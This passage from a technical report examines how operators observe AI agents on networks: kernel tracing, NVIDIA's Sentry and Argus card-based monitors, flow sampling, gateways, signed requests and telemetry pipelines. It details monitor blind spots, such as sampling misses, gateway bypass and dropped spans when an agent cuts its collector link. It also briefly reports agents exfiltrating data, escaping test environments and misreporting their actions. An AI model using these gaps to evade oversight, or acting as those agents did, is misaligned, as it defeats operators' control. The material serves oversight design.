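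The two kinds of record also differ in scale. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the security vendor Sysdig found about seven processes in the kernel's records for every action in an agent's log. Sysdig calls this an "early insight" from the product it was launching, and the article gives no sample size or method. The ratio must depend heavily on the task, since one query to a network controller may start no new process while compiling a program can start hundreds. A ratio of seven doesn't suggest that the logs are false, because a single accurate entry such as "run the diagnostic script" could easily cover seven processes.

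Operators learn more from comparing the records than from counting them. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, argues in the same article that a mismatch between an agent's report and its actions is itself a detection. If a fault agent reports that it only read error counters, but the kernel recorded a connection to a switch outside its task, the operator has grounds to pause the agent without knowing why it connected.

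A match between an agent's commands and its system calls does not show that the agent is doing what it was asked to do. When the coding agent in Zheng and colleagues' test sent away the list of accounts, its commands and system calls matched well enough for AgentSight to link them, but they did not fit the original task of building a software project. So the operator also needs a trustworthy record of what the agent was asked to do. That is simple when an engineer types a request. But an alarm may start a network-management agent without a human request, in which case the operator needs to have written down beforehand what a repair may involve.

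### Sentry and Argus: a monitor on the network card

A monitor that uses eBPF shares a kernel with the agent. Zheng and colleagues call their observation boundary "tamper-proof", but this holds only while the agent lacks administrative control of the server, and some network-management agents need extensive rights. In case the agent takes control of the server, an operator can place a second monitor on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory.

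The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) introduced such a monitor, Sentry, in September 2026. Its announcement cited reports from AI laboratories of agents that had left their test environments and in some cases misreported what they had done. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026), a technical post from October, explains that agents run on the server's main processors while Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 card, the server's only path to the AI model. An agent therefore can't get its next response from the model without going through the card.

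Sentry uses two programs from DOCA, NVIDIA's software for these cards. DOCA Tower inspects network traffic and DOCA Argus inspects the server's memory. NVIDIA also offers DOCA Vault and DOCA Flow, which control access to files and network connections.

| Component | What it can read | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Tower | Traffic between agents and models, tools or data services | Requests that break the operator's access rules |
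| Argus | Processes, libraries and connections listed in the server's memory | Nothing directly; it raises events and alerts |
| Vault | File requests to storage that the card presents as a local drive | Opening, reading or writing a file |
| Flow | Packets that pass through the card | Connections, including encrypted ones |

Tower is a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the two ends of a connection. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's October post, Tower terminates the agent's encrypted connection on the network card and checks each request against rules. If the summary is correct, the operator can read prompts on the card without a hook in the agent's encryption library.

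Argus instead uses the network card to read selected parts of a Linux server's memory directly, so the operator doesn't have to install anything on the server, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*. It identifies the server's kernel version, uses a map of that version to find the kernel's tables, and works out from them which processes are running. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a deployment guide for an earlier card, gives examples of the output: new processes with their names and status, hashes of running programs and libraries, and remote-control shells with the addresses at both ends and the number of bytes transferred. An operator can compare a program's hash with the approved version's and investigate if they differ.

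According to NVIDIA's guide to version 3.2.0, Argus extracts information only from kernel structures, which protects privacy but leaves out the text an agent holds in its own memory. It also scans at intervals, and the guide to version 3.0.0 describes a setting for the pause between scans. With a one-second pause, quick scans have only about a 5% chance of catching a command that runs for 50 milliseconds. An eBPF hook on `execve` would record it every time. The card is harder to tamper with, but the kernel gives the fuller record, so an operator that can afford both has reason to run both.

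Blocking from the card has limits too. *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to leave its sandbox, a restricted environment for running software. Cutting the agent off from its model prevents new decisions, but a script that has already changed twenty of forty switches may still change the rest. The operator would also have to block the script's connections, which Flow can do only if they pass through the card. Likewise, Vault can't stop a file from being deleted if the server reaches the disk without going through the card.

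### Untested claims for the card

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can contain agents within milliseconds and that its cards detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than "software-only agentless approaches", but it does not say how it measured the speedup. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that there were few details behind the millisecond figure. In October, Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* said it was still unclear whether Sentry could reliably detect all unwanted activity, and pointed out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. None of this trade coverage reports an independent test of Sentry's speed, accuracy or isolation.

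The isolation claim is the most credible, because the monitor runs on a separate processor with its own memory, which ordinary software on the server cannot reach. This design also makes the card a valuable target, because NVIDIA requires Argus to run in a privileged mode to read across the server's memory, and an intruder who took over the card could misuse that access.

The millisecond claim is plausible for cutting a connection, but that step is only the last part of the loop delay. In the earlier example of 200 agents, cutting the time to act from 3 seconds to 5 milliseconds would lower the exposure only from 12,000 actions to about 10,800, because a person still takes 25 seconds to decide. To do much better, the operator has to let software decide, and then the software's accuracy, which is untested, matters more than speed.

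Few operators could check any of this on equipment they already own. HotHardware reported at launch that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. Argus alone also runs on older BlueField cards, though according to NVIDIA's guides, its earlier versions supported only Linux and were tested with only one system for running virtual machines.

### Where observation from below stops

Both methods work only on servers that the operator runs, so they cannot reveal what a third-party agent does on its owner's machines. A cloud provider owns the servers its customers rent and could in principle read their memory from a card, but customers may well refuse. Some pay for confidential computing, which NVIDIA describes as protecting data in use from insider and infrastructure threats. This protection is meant to keep the provider out too. Many routers and switches run closed operating systems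 on which operators can't load their own eBPF programs, so even on its own network an operator may be able to observe the agent's server this way but not the devices the agent changes.

Reading prompts at the encryption library also depends on having the right hook. Bao and colleagues say that adapting AgentLoupe to another agent framework only requires attaching it to the correct entry point, but someone has to find that point, and a software update can move it or bring in a different library. The monitor would then still record system calls but miss the text that explains them. Operators should test the hooks after every update and raise an alarm when an agent connects to its model and no text appears. Working hooks collect the sensitive content that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

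Remote tools leave a larger gap for network management. When the configuration agent calls `apply_config`, the controller does the work, and the kernel of the agent's server records a connection and some data going each way. With a working hook, the operator can also read the request and the reply. Neither source shows which routers the controller changed, in what order, or whether the reply was accurate. An operator that runs the controller can monitor that machine too and join the two sets of records, but if another company hosts the tool, the operator has only the request and the reply.

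## Observation from network traffic and gateways

Routers and switches produce their own records, which operators can use to check what a controller did in response to an agent's request. Operators collected such records long before AI agents existed, and producing them doesn't require the agent's cooperation.

### What routers and switches already report

Device counters are the oldest source. A monitoring system polls each router or switch for running totals, such as the bytes and errors on each port, usually through the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP). With streaming telemetry, a collector subscribes once, and the device then sends the chosen values at a fixed interval or whenever one changes. The main protocols for this are gNMI, from the operators' group OpenConfig, and YANG-Push, from the IETF.

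A flow record summarises the packets that share the same addresses, port numbers and protocol. A router counts these packets and exports the totals in a format such as IPFIX, an IETF standard. A packet sample is a copy of the first part of one packet in every N. A switch sends the copy on almost immediately.

| Source | Usual timing | What it reveals about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Device counters | Every 1 to 5 minutes | A surge in traffic, or errors that follow a change |
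| Streaming telemetry | Every few seconds to a minute, or when a value changes | Which settings changed on which device |
| Flow records | When the flow ends; for long flows, every 1 to 30 minutes | Which systems the agent contacted, when, and how much data moved |
| Packet samples | Within about a second | That a large transfer is under way, and between which addresses |

For a network-management agent, reports of changed settings are the most useful. In the link repair, the agent's span for the configuration change arrived only after the change was complete. A router with an on-change subscription can report a new setting about a second after applying it, so the operator can follow the change from router to router and check whether the controller's reply was accurate. Not all devices support on-change reports for every setting, so operators should test for support before relying on these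 reports.

Some devices also report which account made a change, but if the controller logs in to every router under one name, that name won't identify the agent behind the request. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, similarly warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that when a proxy uses one shared credential, all agents look alike in the logs. He would give each agent its own identity and attach the identity of the person who made the request, so that the logs show both.

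Wu and colleagues object that "gRPC, SNMP, YANG Push" can't capture an agent's reasoning or the context of its decisions. They are right about the data that devices send, although gRPC only transports messages and can also carry OpenTelemetry data. But an operator doesn't need the agent's reasoning to find out whether a router is dropping traffic.

Slow reporting is a more serious weakness. If a monitoring system reads counters every five minutes, an average of two and a half minutes passes between an event and the next reading. In that time, the fleet of 200 agents, each taking two actions a second, would complete 200 × 2 × 150 = 60,000 actions. Streaming the same counters every ten seconds cuts the average delay to five seconds and the number of actions to 2,000. Any time spent deciding how to respond adds to these figures.

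### What sampling misses

Busy switches can't copy every packet, so they sample. If a switch picks each packet independently with a probability of 1 in N, the chance that it misses all k packets of a flow is:

*chance of missing the flow = (1 − 1/N)^k*

If the operator samples 1 packet in 1,000 (N = 1,000) and a flow has 50 packets (k = 50), the probability of missing the whole flow is 0.999^50, or about 95%. Yet 50 packets are more than enough to send a command to a router. Sampling 1 packet in 100 still misses about 60% of these flows. Sampling 1 in 1,000 misses a flow of 5,000 packets less than 1% of the time.

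Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 runs of agents on cloud servers, which produced 276,417 flows and 104 gigabytes of traffic. The average was about 89 flows per run and 376 kilobytes per flow. If packets average 1,000 bytes, a sampler that records 1 in 1,000 packets would miss an average-sized flow 69% of the time but would catch about 33 packets from the average run. The operator would know that the agent had been active but would have no list of what it had contacted.

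Packet sampling can detect an agent that copies a customer database, because the copy sends millions of packets across the network and thousands of them appear in the samples, but it is likely to miss a short command that takes a border router out of service. Many operators manage their devices over a separate network, where traffic is light enough to export a flow record for every connection. Operators who give agents access to that network should export these records.

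A complete flow record arrives only after the connection closes. Agent software often keeps one connection to its model open and sends many calls over it, so a single record can cover a whole task. If the fault agent's connection closes at second 36, its record arrives when the repair is already over.

### What encryption leaves visible

TLS encrypts the content of a connection, but anyone on the path can still read the addresses at both ends and the time, direction and size of each packet. They can also see which encryption methods the client supports, because the client lists them in its first message. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that tools called JA3 and JA4 use this list to calculate a fingerprint of the client's software library. Many programs share a library, so the fingerprint narrows the possibilities but does not identify the agent.

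The first message of a TLS connection has usually contained the server's name in plain text, which lets an operator distinguish a connection to a model provider from one to a news site at the same IP address. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), an extension to TLS, moves that name into an encrypted part of the message. The only name the operator can still read is a general one for the company that hosts the service, often a content delivery network with thousands of customers.

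The operator can still identify a model provider by its IP address if the provider uses its own addresses, but if the provider is behind a shared host, the address identifies only the host. An operator that runs its users' DNS resolver can also log the names their machines look up, though software can bypass that log by sending encrypted queries to another company's resolver.

### Recognising agents by their traffic

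Agents produce a traffic pattern that web browsing lacks. They wait for a model, call a tool, wait again and send the result back, and each tool has its own delays and data sizes. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, divided encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents into short intervals, counted the packets and bytes in each, and trained a neural network on the counts. The network identified the agent correctly 86.7% of the time when all the traffic came from those 50. Its F1 score, which combines the share of identifications that were correct with the share of each agent's traffic that it found, was 0.866. When the test included agents absent from the training data, the median F1 score for the 50 stayed above 0.80.

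These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work with real users, who often ask casual questions. Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts that made each agent use its characteristic functions, because an agent that writes emails, for example, produces no distinctive traffic when someone asks it a casual question about health.

Li and colleagues tested whether network traffic can reveal what an agent is doing. They ran agents on 20 tasks in five scenarios, one of which was misuse for cyberattacks. They tested 13 existing classifiers, hiding the addresses so that the classifiers couldn't memorise them. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at telling malicious runs from harmless ones.

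That figure means little, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. A program that labelled every run harmless would have scored 90.4%, the same as the weakest method, which caught 3 of the 20 malicious runs. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 and raised two false alarms. On a network where one run in a thousand is malicious, those rates would produce about 106 false alarms and 8 or 9 correct ones in 10,000 runs, though two false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence.

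Recognising the scenario was harder still, with a best accuracy of 72.7%. One basic difficulty is that an agent writing attack code exchanges text with its model, just as an agent writing any other code does. Deep Fingerprinting and the other methods designed to recognise websites used the traffic of a whole run, so as tested they would produce a result only after the agent had finished.

An operator whose own website receives the agent's requests can observe more, because encryption ends at its server. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site with five small tasks and sent six web agents, human visitors and three conventional crawlers to it. They recorded the TLS and HTTP details of each request, its timing, and every click, scroll and mouse movement. Claude's and Gemini's agents sent almost identical requests but moved the mouse and typed differently. A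 simple decision tree using all these features identified every type of visitor correctly.

After three requests, though, the F1 score was only a little above 60%, and three requests may be enough to place an order. Mouse movements also help only with agents that operate a browser, because an agent that calls the site's API directly doesn't produce any.

All three teams generated their own traffic under controlled conditions, and none tested its classifier on ordinary carrier or company traffic. Li and colleagues ran each task in an isolated network and drew their training and test runs from the same 20 tasks, so their results don't show how well the methods would handle a new kind of task or an agent whose packets mix with those of many other programs. An update to an agent or its model can also change the traffic pattern. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, traffic recognition requires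 a capture point on the network path and a trained model for each agent and provider, and it gives only a probable answer that doesn't identify the process or user. Operators can use it to decide where to investigate, but it is weak grounds for disconnecting someone.

### How a gateway reads an agent's calls

A gateway removes most of this guesswork because, unlike a router, it handles an agent's calls in plain text. A call goes through it in five steps:

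1. The agent's software opens an encrypted connection to the gateway, whose address the operator has entered in place of the model provider's or tool server's.
2. The gateway decrypts the request and checks the agent's credential.
3. It parses the request. A model call contains the model's name and the prompt, a tool call over MCP contains the tool's name and arguments, and a call to another agent contains the task that the first agent is delegating.
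4. It attaches identifiers for the trace, the agent and the customer or department, and writes a record.
5. It opens a second encrypted connection to the destination, forwards the request, and treats the reply in the same way.

The agent connects to the gateway openly, so the operator doesn't have to break any encryption. An enterprise can also intercept connections that staff software tries to make directly to a provider. To do that, it must first install its own certificate on every machine, and some programs accept only their provider's certificate.

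If the operator routed every call in the link repair through a gateway, it would see the four model calls, the three tool calls and the delegation to the second agent. The request to apply the configuration, with its arguments, would reach the gateway at second 18, 12 seconds before the agent's own span. The operator can also block the call at the gateway. One gateway can cover agents from several vendors, whereas AgentSight and AgentLoupe need hooks on every server.

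Wang and colleagues, whose draft from the Chinese institute CAICT also covers instrumentation inside the agent, set separate rules for collection at gateways.

| Strength | Rules for collection at the gateway |
|---|---|
| Must | Create or pass on a trace identifier; record start and end times, tokens in and out, estimated cost and status; label every record with customer, agent and model; report without delaying the request; support adjustable sampling |
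| Should | Link the trace identifier to the agent's own spans; keep those links briefly for quick look-up; control access by customer and role; support masking of sensitive inputs and outputs |
| May | Collect packet loss, bandwidth and connection state; add the operator's own labels |

These rules suit billing better than oversight. Gateways must record token counts and costs but can omit a tool's name and arguments, although the draft requires instrumentation inside the agent to record the arguments. A gateway that followed only the compulsory rules could record that the configuration agent made a 12-second call that used no tokens, without recording which router it changed. The draft requires a start time but doesn't require the gateway to send the record when the call starts, so the record may arrive too late to give the operator the 12-second advantage.

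Sampling is dangerous here for the same reason as on a switch. If the operator keeps one request in ten to save storage, any single configuration change has a 90% chance of going unrecorded. A sensible setting would keep every call to a tool that can change something and sample only read-only calls.

The draft's rule against delaying requests means that agents keep working when the logging system fails. An operator may prefer to hold calls that change the network until the record is safely stored, but this would mean departing from the draft.

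Trace identifiers also depend on the agent more than the rules suggest. If the agent's software doesn't pass on the identifier the gateway created, the eight calls in the link repair become eight separate traces.

### Traffic that avoids the gateway

The script that opened forty connections from a single tool call would have bypassed the gateway because it connected directly from the server. Staff can also run agents on laptops with personal accounts. A model that runs on the agent's own server produces no network traffic.

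When a tool runs at the model provider, the operator cannot see all of its network activity. Li and colleagues found that the coding agent Claude Code hands web searches to its model's provider, so a search appears on the network as traffic to the model. When the agent fetched a particular page, however, its own machine looked up the site's name and downloaded the page. A gateway can record a search request and its results, but not the connections the provider makes in between.

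Flow records help operators find such gaps. If an agent's server should talk only to the gateway, any flow from it to another address is either a configuration mistake or a call that bypassed the gateway, and the operator can find it without decrypting anything. The flow records have to come from a switch or router, since an agent with administrative rights could alter records on its own server.

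Three US agencies recommend closing the direct routes. Their practices, published on 16 October 2026, call for strict lists of permitted destinations and for routing the traffic through a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also advise organisations to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but a network operator that runs agents on its own equipment has the same problem. An agent can bypass the gateway if one forgotten rule lets its server reach the whole internet.

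### Signed requests on the open internet

The operator controls neither a third-party agent's software nor the route its traffic takes. When such an agent visits a website, its request usually includes a "user agent" line that names the software. The line is plain text, and the sender can write anything in it.

Web Bot Auth, a scheme that an IETF working group took up in 2025, replaces that claim with a digital signature. It builds on RFC 9421, the IETF's 2024 standard for signing web requests, and works as follows:

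1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a fixed address under its domain.
2. For each request, its software signs selected parts, including the name of the site it is visiting, with the private key. The signature carries the times at which it was made and at which it expires.
3. The request includes the signature, a list of the signed parts, an identifier for the key and, normally, the address of the public key.
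4. The receiving site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks that the signature matches.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was signing the requests that ChatGPT's browsing agent sent, and Amazon offered signing in the browser it hosts for customers' agents. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, was checking the signatures for those websites.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the parts of the request it covers for that site, and that the key belongs to the domain that published it. It doesn't prove who instructed the agent, which model was running or whether the agent's purpose was honest. If a company signs for all its customers with the same key, the site can complain to the company but can't tell one customer's agent from another's. The signature doesn't protect the request's body from alteration unless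 it also covers a fingerprint of the body.

The signature also travels inside the encrypted connection, so a carrier in the middle can't tell whether there is one. The site can check it, as can a company such as Cloudflare that decrypts traffic for the site.

A request without a signature may come from a person, an old crawler or an agent whose owner never adopted the scheme, so the site still has to guess which from mouse movements and timing. Blocking all unsigned requests would, for now, block nearly all human visitors.

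### What NIST asks of agent identities

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and a log that the agent can't alter should record its actions.

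Web Bot Auth meets only part of the first demand, because it ties a request to a company, while NIST wants a trail back to whoever launched the agent. The tenets would also rule out the shared credentials that Thakker warns about. They also address people giving their own passwords to their agents, a habit that defeats any signature. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST had observed this habit by August. The website receives a valid customer login and has little reason to suspect that software is using it.

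NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, said at a conference that standards are normally much more mature when the agency begins this kind of project.

The project also began with a narrower scope than the open internet. It grew out of a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which the law firm Hogan Lovells summarised in *Shaping the future of AI security*. NIST did not then aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources, though it left room to add them later. The tenets cover both consumer and enterprise uses, but they are design advice, and a carrier can't require the owner of an agent crossing its network to follow them.

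### Legal limits on inspection

Even if a carrier could recognise every agent on its network, the law might not allow it to. In the European Union, Article 5 of the ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit the interception, storage and surveillance of communications on public networks without the users' consent, unless legislation authorises it for purposes such as national security or the investigation of crime. The prohibition covers traffic data as well as content, so recognising agents from packet sizes and times is not exempt just because the carrier decrypts nothing.

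Carriers may process traffic data to deliver communications, manage traffic, send bills and detect fraud. Under Article 6, they must erase the data or anonymise it once they no longer need it for a permitted purpose. These purposes clearly cover counting bytes on a congested link, but they do not cover building a profile of which customers use which agents. The carrier would also have to analyse everybody's traffic to find the agents.

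Experiments with encrypted traffic suggest that legal concern about traffic data is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues tried to guess which of twelve occupational groups people belonged to from the agents they consulted. The right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated users in the occupations most exposed to AI, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real participants. Three random guesses would succeed about a quarter of the time if the groups were the same size. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an earlier attack that reconstructed 27% of an assistant's encrypted responses from the lengths of the fragments they arrived in.

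The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 also bars ordinary traffic management from monitoring the specific content of traffic. BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, allows carriers to use the addresses and port numbers in packet headers but treats what comes after those headers as content. The server name in a TLS connection comes after them, so a carrier that sorts traffic by server name appears to break this rule even where ECH isn't in use. The Regulation permits some stronger measures to protect a network's security, but only for as long as necessary.

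An enterprise has much more freedom with its own agents because it is a party to the calls that pass through its gateway. A website is likewise a party to the agent requests it receives. When employees type the prompts, the gateway's logs contain personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and national employment law apply. The enterprise then needs a lawful reason to keep the prompts, must tell its staff that it keeps them, and can't keep them indefinitely in case an investigation someday requires them.

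## Collecting, ordering and joining the records

Agent software, kernels, network cards, routers and gateways each produce records in a different place and format. To judge a task while it runs, an operator has to collect these records, put them in order and work out which describe the same action. This work accounts for part of the loop delay, and records can go missing at every stage.

### How long a record takes to arrive

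OpenTelemetry's library buffers finished spans in the agent's own process and sends them in batches to a collector, a program that receives telemetry from many machines. The collector forwards them to a stream processor, which handles records as they arrive rather than waiting for a database query. The processor adds context, such as the agent's recent history, and passes the records to a detector, a set of rules or a model that checks them for signs of a problem.

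Most published delays for these stages are settings, not measurements. By default, the library sends spans every five seconds and log records every second, according to OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification*. The collector's batching step then waits up to 200 milliseconds by default, according to Grafana, a maker of monitoring software, or until it holds 8,192 records, according to *Batch Processor* (2026). Records sent to a database wait again. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance*, a guide for users of that database, recommends a delay of three seconds below 1,000 events a second and at most half a second above 50,000, so a quiet network gets its records later than a busy one.

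Pathak and Jain (2026) measured a whole pipeline in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Their prototype monitored five agents that processed orders for an online shop. It sent spans through Apache Kafka, an open-source system for passing streams of records between programs, to an engine with 25 rules.

| Stage | Delay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
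| Local buffer, spans | Up to 5 s | Default setting |
| Local buffer, log records | Up to 1 s | Default setting |
| Collector | Up to 0.2 s | Default setting |
| Batching before a database | 0.1 to 3 s | Recommended setting |
| Whole pipeline, end of span to alarm | 8.4 ms (median) | Measured on a prototype |
| Whole pipeline, end of span to enforcement | 127 ms (median) | Measured on a prototype |

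With the slowest of these settings, a span takes up to 8.2 seconds (5 + 0.2 + 3) to reach a database. In that time, the fleet of 200 agents, each taking two actions a second, would complete 3,280 actions, compared with about 51 in 127 milliseconds. When Pathak and Jain ran the same workload with OpenTelemetry and an ordinary dashboard, detection took 15.2 seconds.

Their fast figures should be read with some caution. A median of 8.4 milliseconds leaves no room for a five-second buffer, so the prototype must have sent its spans almost at once. A separate scaling test gave a median latency of 62 milliseconds for five agents, and Pathak and Jain don't explain how that relates to the 127. They measure latency from the end of a span, yet claim to have blocked 98.3% of violations before "the operation" was complete. Both can be true only if "the operation" means a longer workflow in which the violating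 span was an early step.

In the link repair, the controller starts applying the new configuration at second 18 and finishes at second 30. With the default timers, a span for that step may not leave the agent's machine until second 35, but a log record written when the step starts leaves by second 19.

The buffer is also small, holding only 2,048 spans, and OpenTelemetry's *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions* notes that the library drops spans once the buffer is full. If the whole fleet ran in one process and produced ten spans per action, it would generate 4,000 spans a second and fill the buffer in half a second. The library allows an export 30 seconds before giving up, and at that rate a stall that long would lose nearly 118,000 spans. An agent that cuts its own server's connection to the collector causes this kind of stall.

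### How much there is to carry

A larger fleet shows what the pipeline may have to handle. The figures here are an illustration, not a measurement:

*100,000 agents × 1 action a second × 10 spans per action × 2 kB per span = 2 GB a second*

That is about 173 TB a day, well within what large companies already produce. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mint*, report that one e-commerce system at Alibaba generated 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day in February and March 2024, roughly 120 to 135 times as much. The illustration may also be too high. Pathak and Jain put a 50-agent company deployment at over 10,000 exchanges between agents an hour, or about one per agent every 18 seconds, though agents also take actions that involve no other agent.

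Storage is still expensive. At $0.50 per gibibyte per month, the price Huang and colleagues use, keeping 30 days of the illustration's traces would cost about $2.4 million a month. Processing is the other constraint, because the fleet would produce a million spans a second, about 44 times the 22,847 events a second that Pathak and Jain's prototype handled on three machines.

The 2 kB also leaves no room for prompts. If one span in ten carried a 100 kB prompt, the total would rise from 2 to 12 GB a second, or about a petabyte a day. Most of that volume would be prompt text that people read only when something goes wrong.

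### Choosing which traces to keep

Operators usually reduce the volume by sampling. Trace sampling differs from packet sampling in that it keeps or drops whole tasks.

In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a task whether to keep its trace, typically by a calculation on the trace identifier, so that every system handling the task makes the same choice. This saves the work of producing and sending the dropped spans. But because the decision comes before anything has gone wrong, it can't ensure that traces with errors are kept, as OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* notes. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jaeger, a widely used tracing tool, keeps 0.1% of traces by default, and that some production systems keep as few as 0.001%. At 0.1%, if an agent breaks a router during a task, there is a 99.9% chance that the task's trace wasn't kept.

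Tail sampling collects all the spans in a trace before deciding whether to keep it, so it can keep every trace that contains an error or a particular tool. Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling* describes a sampler that, by default, waits 30 seconds after receiving a trace's first span before deciding. In the link repair, the first span to finish ends at second 4. Even if that span reaches the sampler immediately, the sampler decides at second 34, four seconds after the controller has finished changing the network.

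The sampler also has to hold every trace in memory while it waits. By default it holds up to 50,000 traces, then evicts the oldest. If the 100,000 agents in the illustration spent all their time on 36-second repairs, they would start about 2,800 traces a second and fill a single sampler in 18 seconds, well before the first decision was due. Adding samplers helps only if all the spans of a trace reach the same one. Zhang and colleagues found that tail sampling with OpenTelemetry could halve an application's throughput and add up to 200 MB of traffic a second per machine.

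An operator can set Grafana's sampler to decide as soon as any rule matches. The sampler would then mark a trace for keeping when a span for `apply_config` arrived, but this only affects which traces are stored. An operator who wants to intercept agents should run the detector on the stream before sampling, so that sampling limits only what investigators can look up later.

This loss occurs in practice. At Alibaba, which combined head and tail sampling, 27.17% of engineers' searches for a trace found nothing. In one case, engineers needed requests from four days earlier, and nobody could have known when those requests were made which ones to keep.

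There are three compromises between collecting every span and collecting none. One is Zhang and colleagues' system, Hindsight, in which each machine records all its spans in local memory and overwrites the oldest. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow reply, Hindsight follows markers left along the request's path and collects the spans from every machine involved, within tens of milliseconds. But the memory may reach back only tens of seconds, so Hindsight is better suited to a failed call than to a faulty filter whose effects customers report hours later.

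Mint splits each trace into a pattern, such as a sequence of services, and the values that vary, such as a customer number. It keeps the patterns of all traces and the values of only some. This cut storage to 2.7% of the original and network traffic to 4.2%. Agents' traces are harder to compress this way because agents may take a different route to the same goal each time, which leaves fewer common patterns. In network management, the discarded values might include the name of the router that an agent changed.

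The third compromise is to keep a record of every action and sample only the content. In the illustration with prompts, storing the text for 1% of tasks would bring the volume back from 12 to 2.1 GB a second while preserving each tool call, its target and its result. Pei similarly proposes that whenever collectors keep any event from a session, they should also keep its delegations, rule violations, verification results, recovery attempts and a few other kinds of event. Tool calls aren't on that list, so an operator would have to add them.

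Many operators don't need to sample. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling for systems that produce tens of small traces a second or fewer. Two hundred network-management agents doing back-to-back 36-second repairs start five or six traces a second. Even at 4,000 spans a second, they would produce about 700 GB a day, less than a hundredth of the large fleet's volume.

### Putting events in order

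Each machine timestamps its records using its own clock. Most servers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol, which usually keeps them within a few milliseconds of each other on a local network, but errors of tens of milliseconds are common over the internet. Agents on the same network can easily take conflicting actions within that margin.

For example, a fault agent might tell a configuration agent to move traffic to link B. The configuration agent does so, but a maintenance agent whose clock is 50 milliseconds slow shuts link B for repairs as part of an unrelated task, and customers lose service.

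| Event | True time (s) | Recorded time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault agent instructs configuration agent | 10.000 | 10.000 |
| Configuration agent moves traffic to link B | 10.040 | 10.040 |
| Maintenance agent shuts link B | 10.070 | 10.020 |

In reality, the maintenance agent shut a link that was carrying traffic. But if the records are sorted by their recorded times, the link appears to have been down already when the configuration agent moved traffic onto it, so the configuration agent looks responsible. An engineer who trusted that order would add a check to the wrong agent, and the maintenance agent could shut another busy link the next day. Pei's rules for assigning blame depend on finding the earliest decisive event from which the system could still have recovered, so a wrong order can produce a wrong verdict.

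Pei requires each agent to number its own events. This fixes the order of events within one agent and exposes gaps, but it doesn't establish whether event 12 from one agent came before or after event 7 from another.

Causal links are more reliable than clocks because an instruction must precede the action it caused, so Pei gives them priority when the two conflict. In the example, the configuration agent's span lists the fault agent's span as its parent, so the order of those two events is certain whatever the clocks show. But causal links give only a partial order. No chain of instructions or messages connects the maintenance agent to the others, so the links can't show whether it acted before or after them, which is the comparison that matters here.

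If both changes pass through the controller, it can record their order by numbering them as it applies them. Otherwise, the operator should check whether the timestamps are far enough apart to establish the order. If every clock is within 50 milliseconds of the true time, two timestamps prove an order only when they are more than 100 milliseconds apart. The conflicting events in the table are 20 milliseconds apart, so the operator should enter "order unknown". This test requires knowing how accurate each clock is, and Pei recommends recording that.

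Records arriving out of order are a larger problem than clocks for a detector working in real time. With OpenTelemetry's default buffer, one agent's span may arrive almost immediately and another's nearly five seconds late. The detector can wait for late records, which adds up to five seconds to the loop delay, or assess the records it has and revise the result later. Waiting makes sense before assigning blame, but is unnecessary once the detector has received a record of a forbidden action.

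### Matching records of the same action

An agent, a gateway and a kernel may all record one call to `apply_config`, but no single identifier appears in all three records.

| Record | Identifiers it can hold |
|---|---|
| Agent's span | Trace and span identifiers, process number |
| Gateway's record | Trace identifier, agent identifier, address and port of the connection |
| Kernel's record | Process number, address and port of the connection |

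An operator can join the first two through the trace identifier, the last two through the connection, and the first and third through the process number. The three matches should agree. When many calls share a connection, the operator can't tell them apart by port number and has to use the timestamps. AgentLoupe's labels help when a process started long after the agent that caused it.

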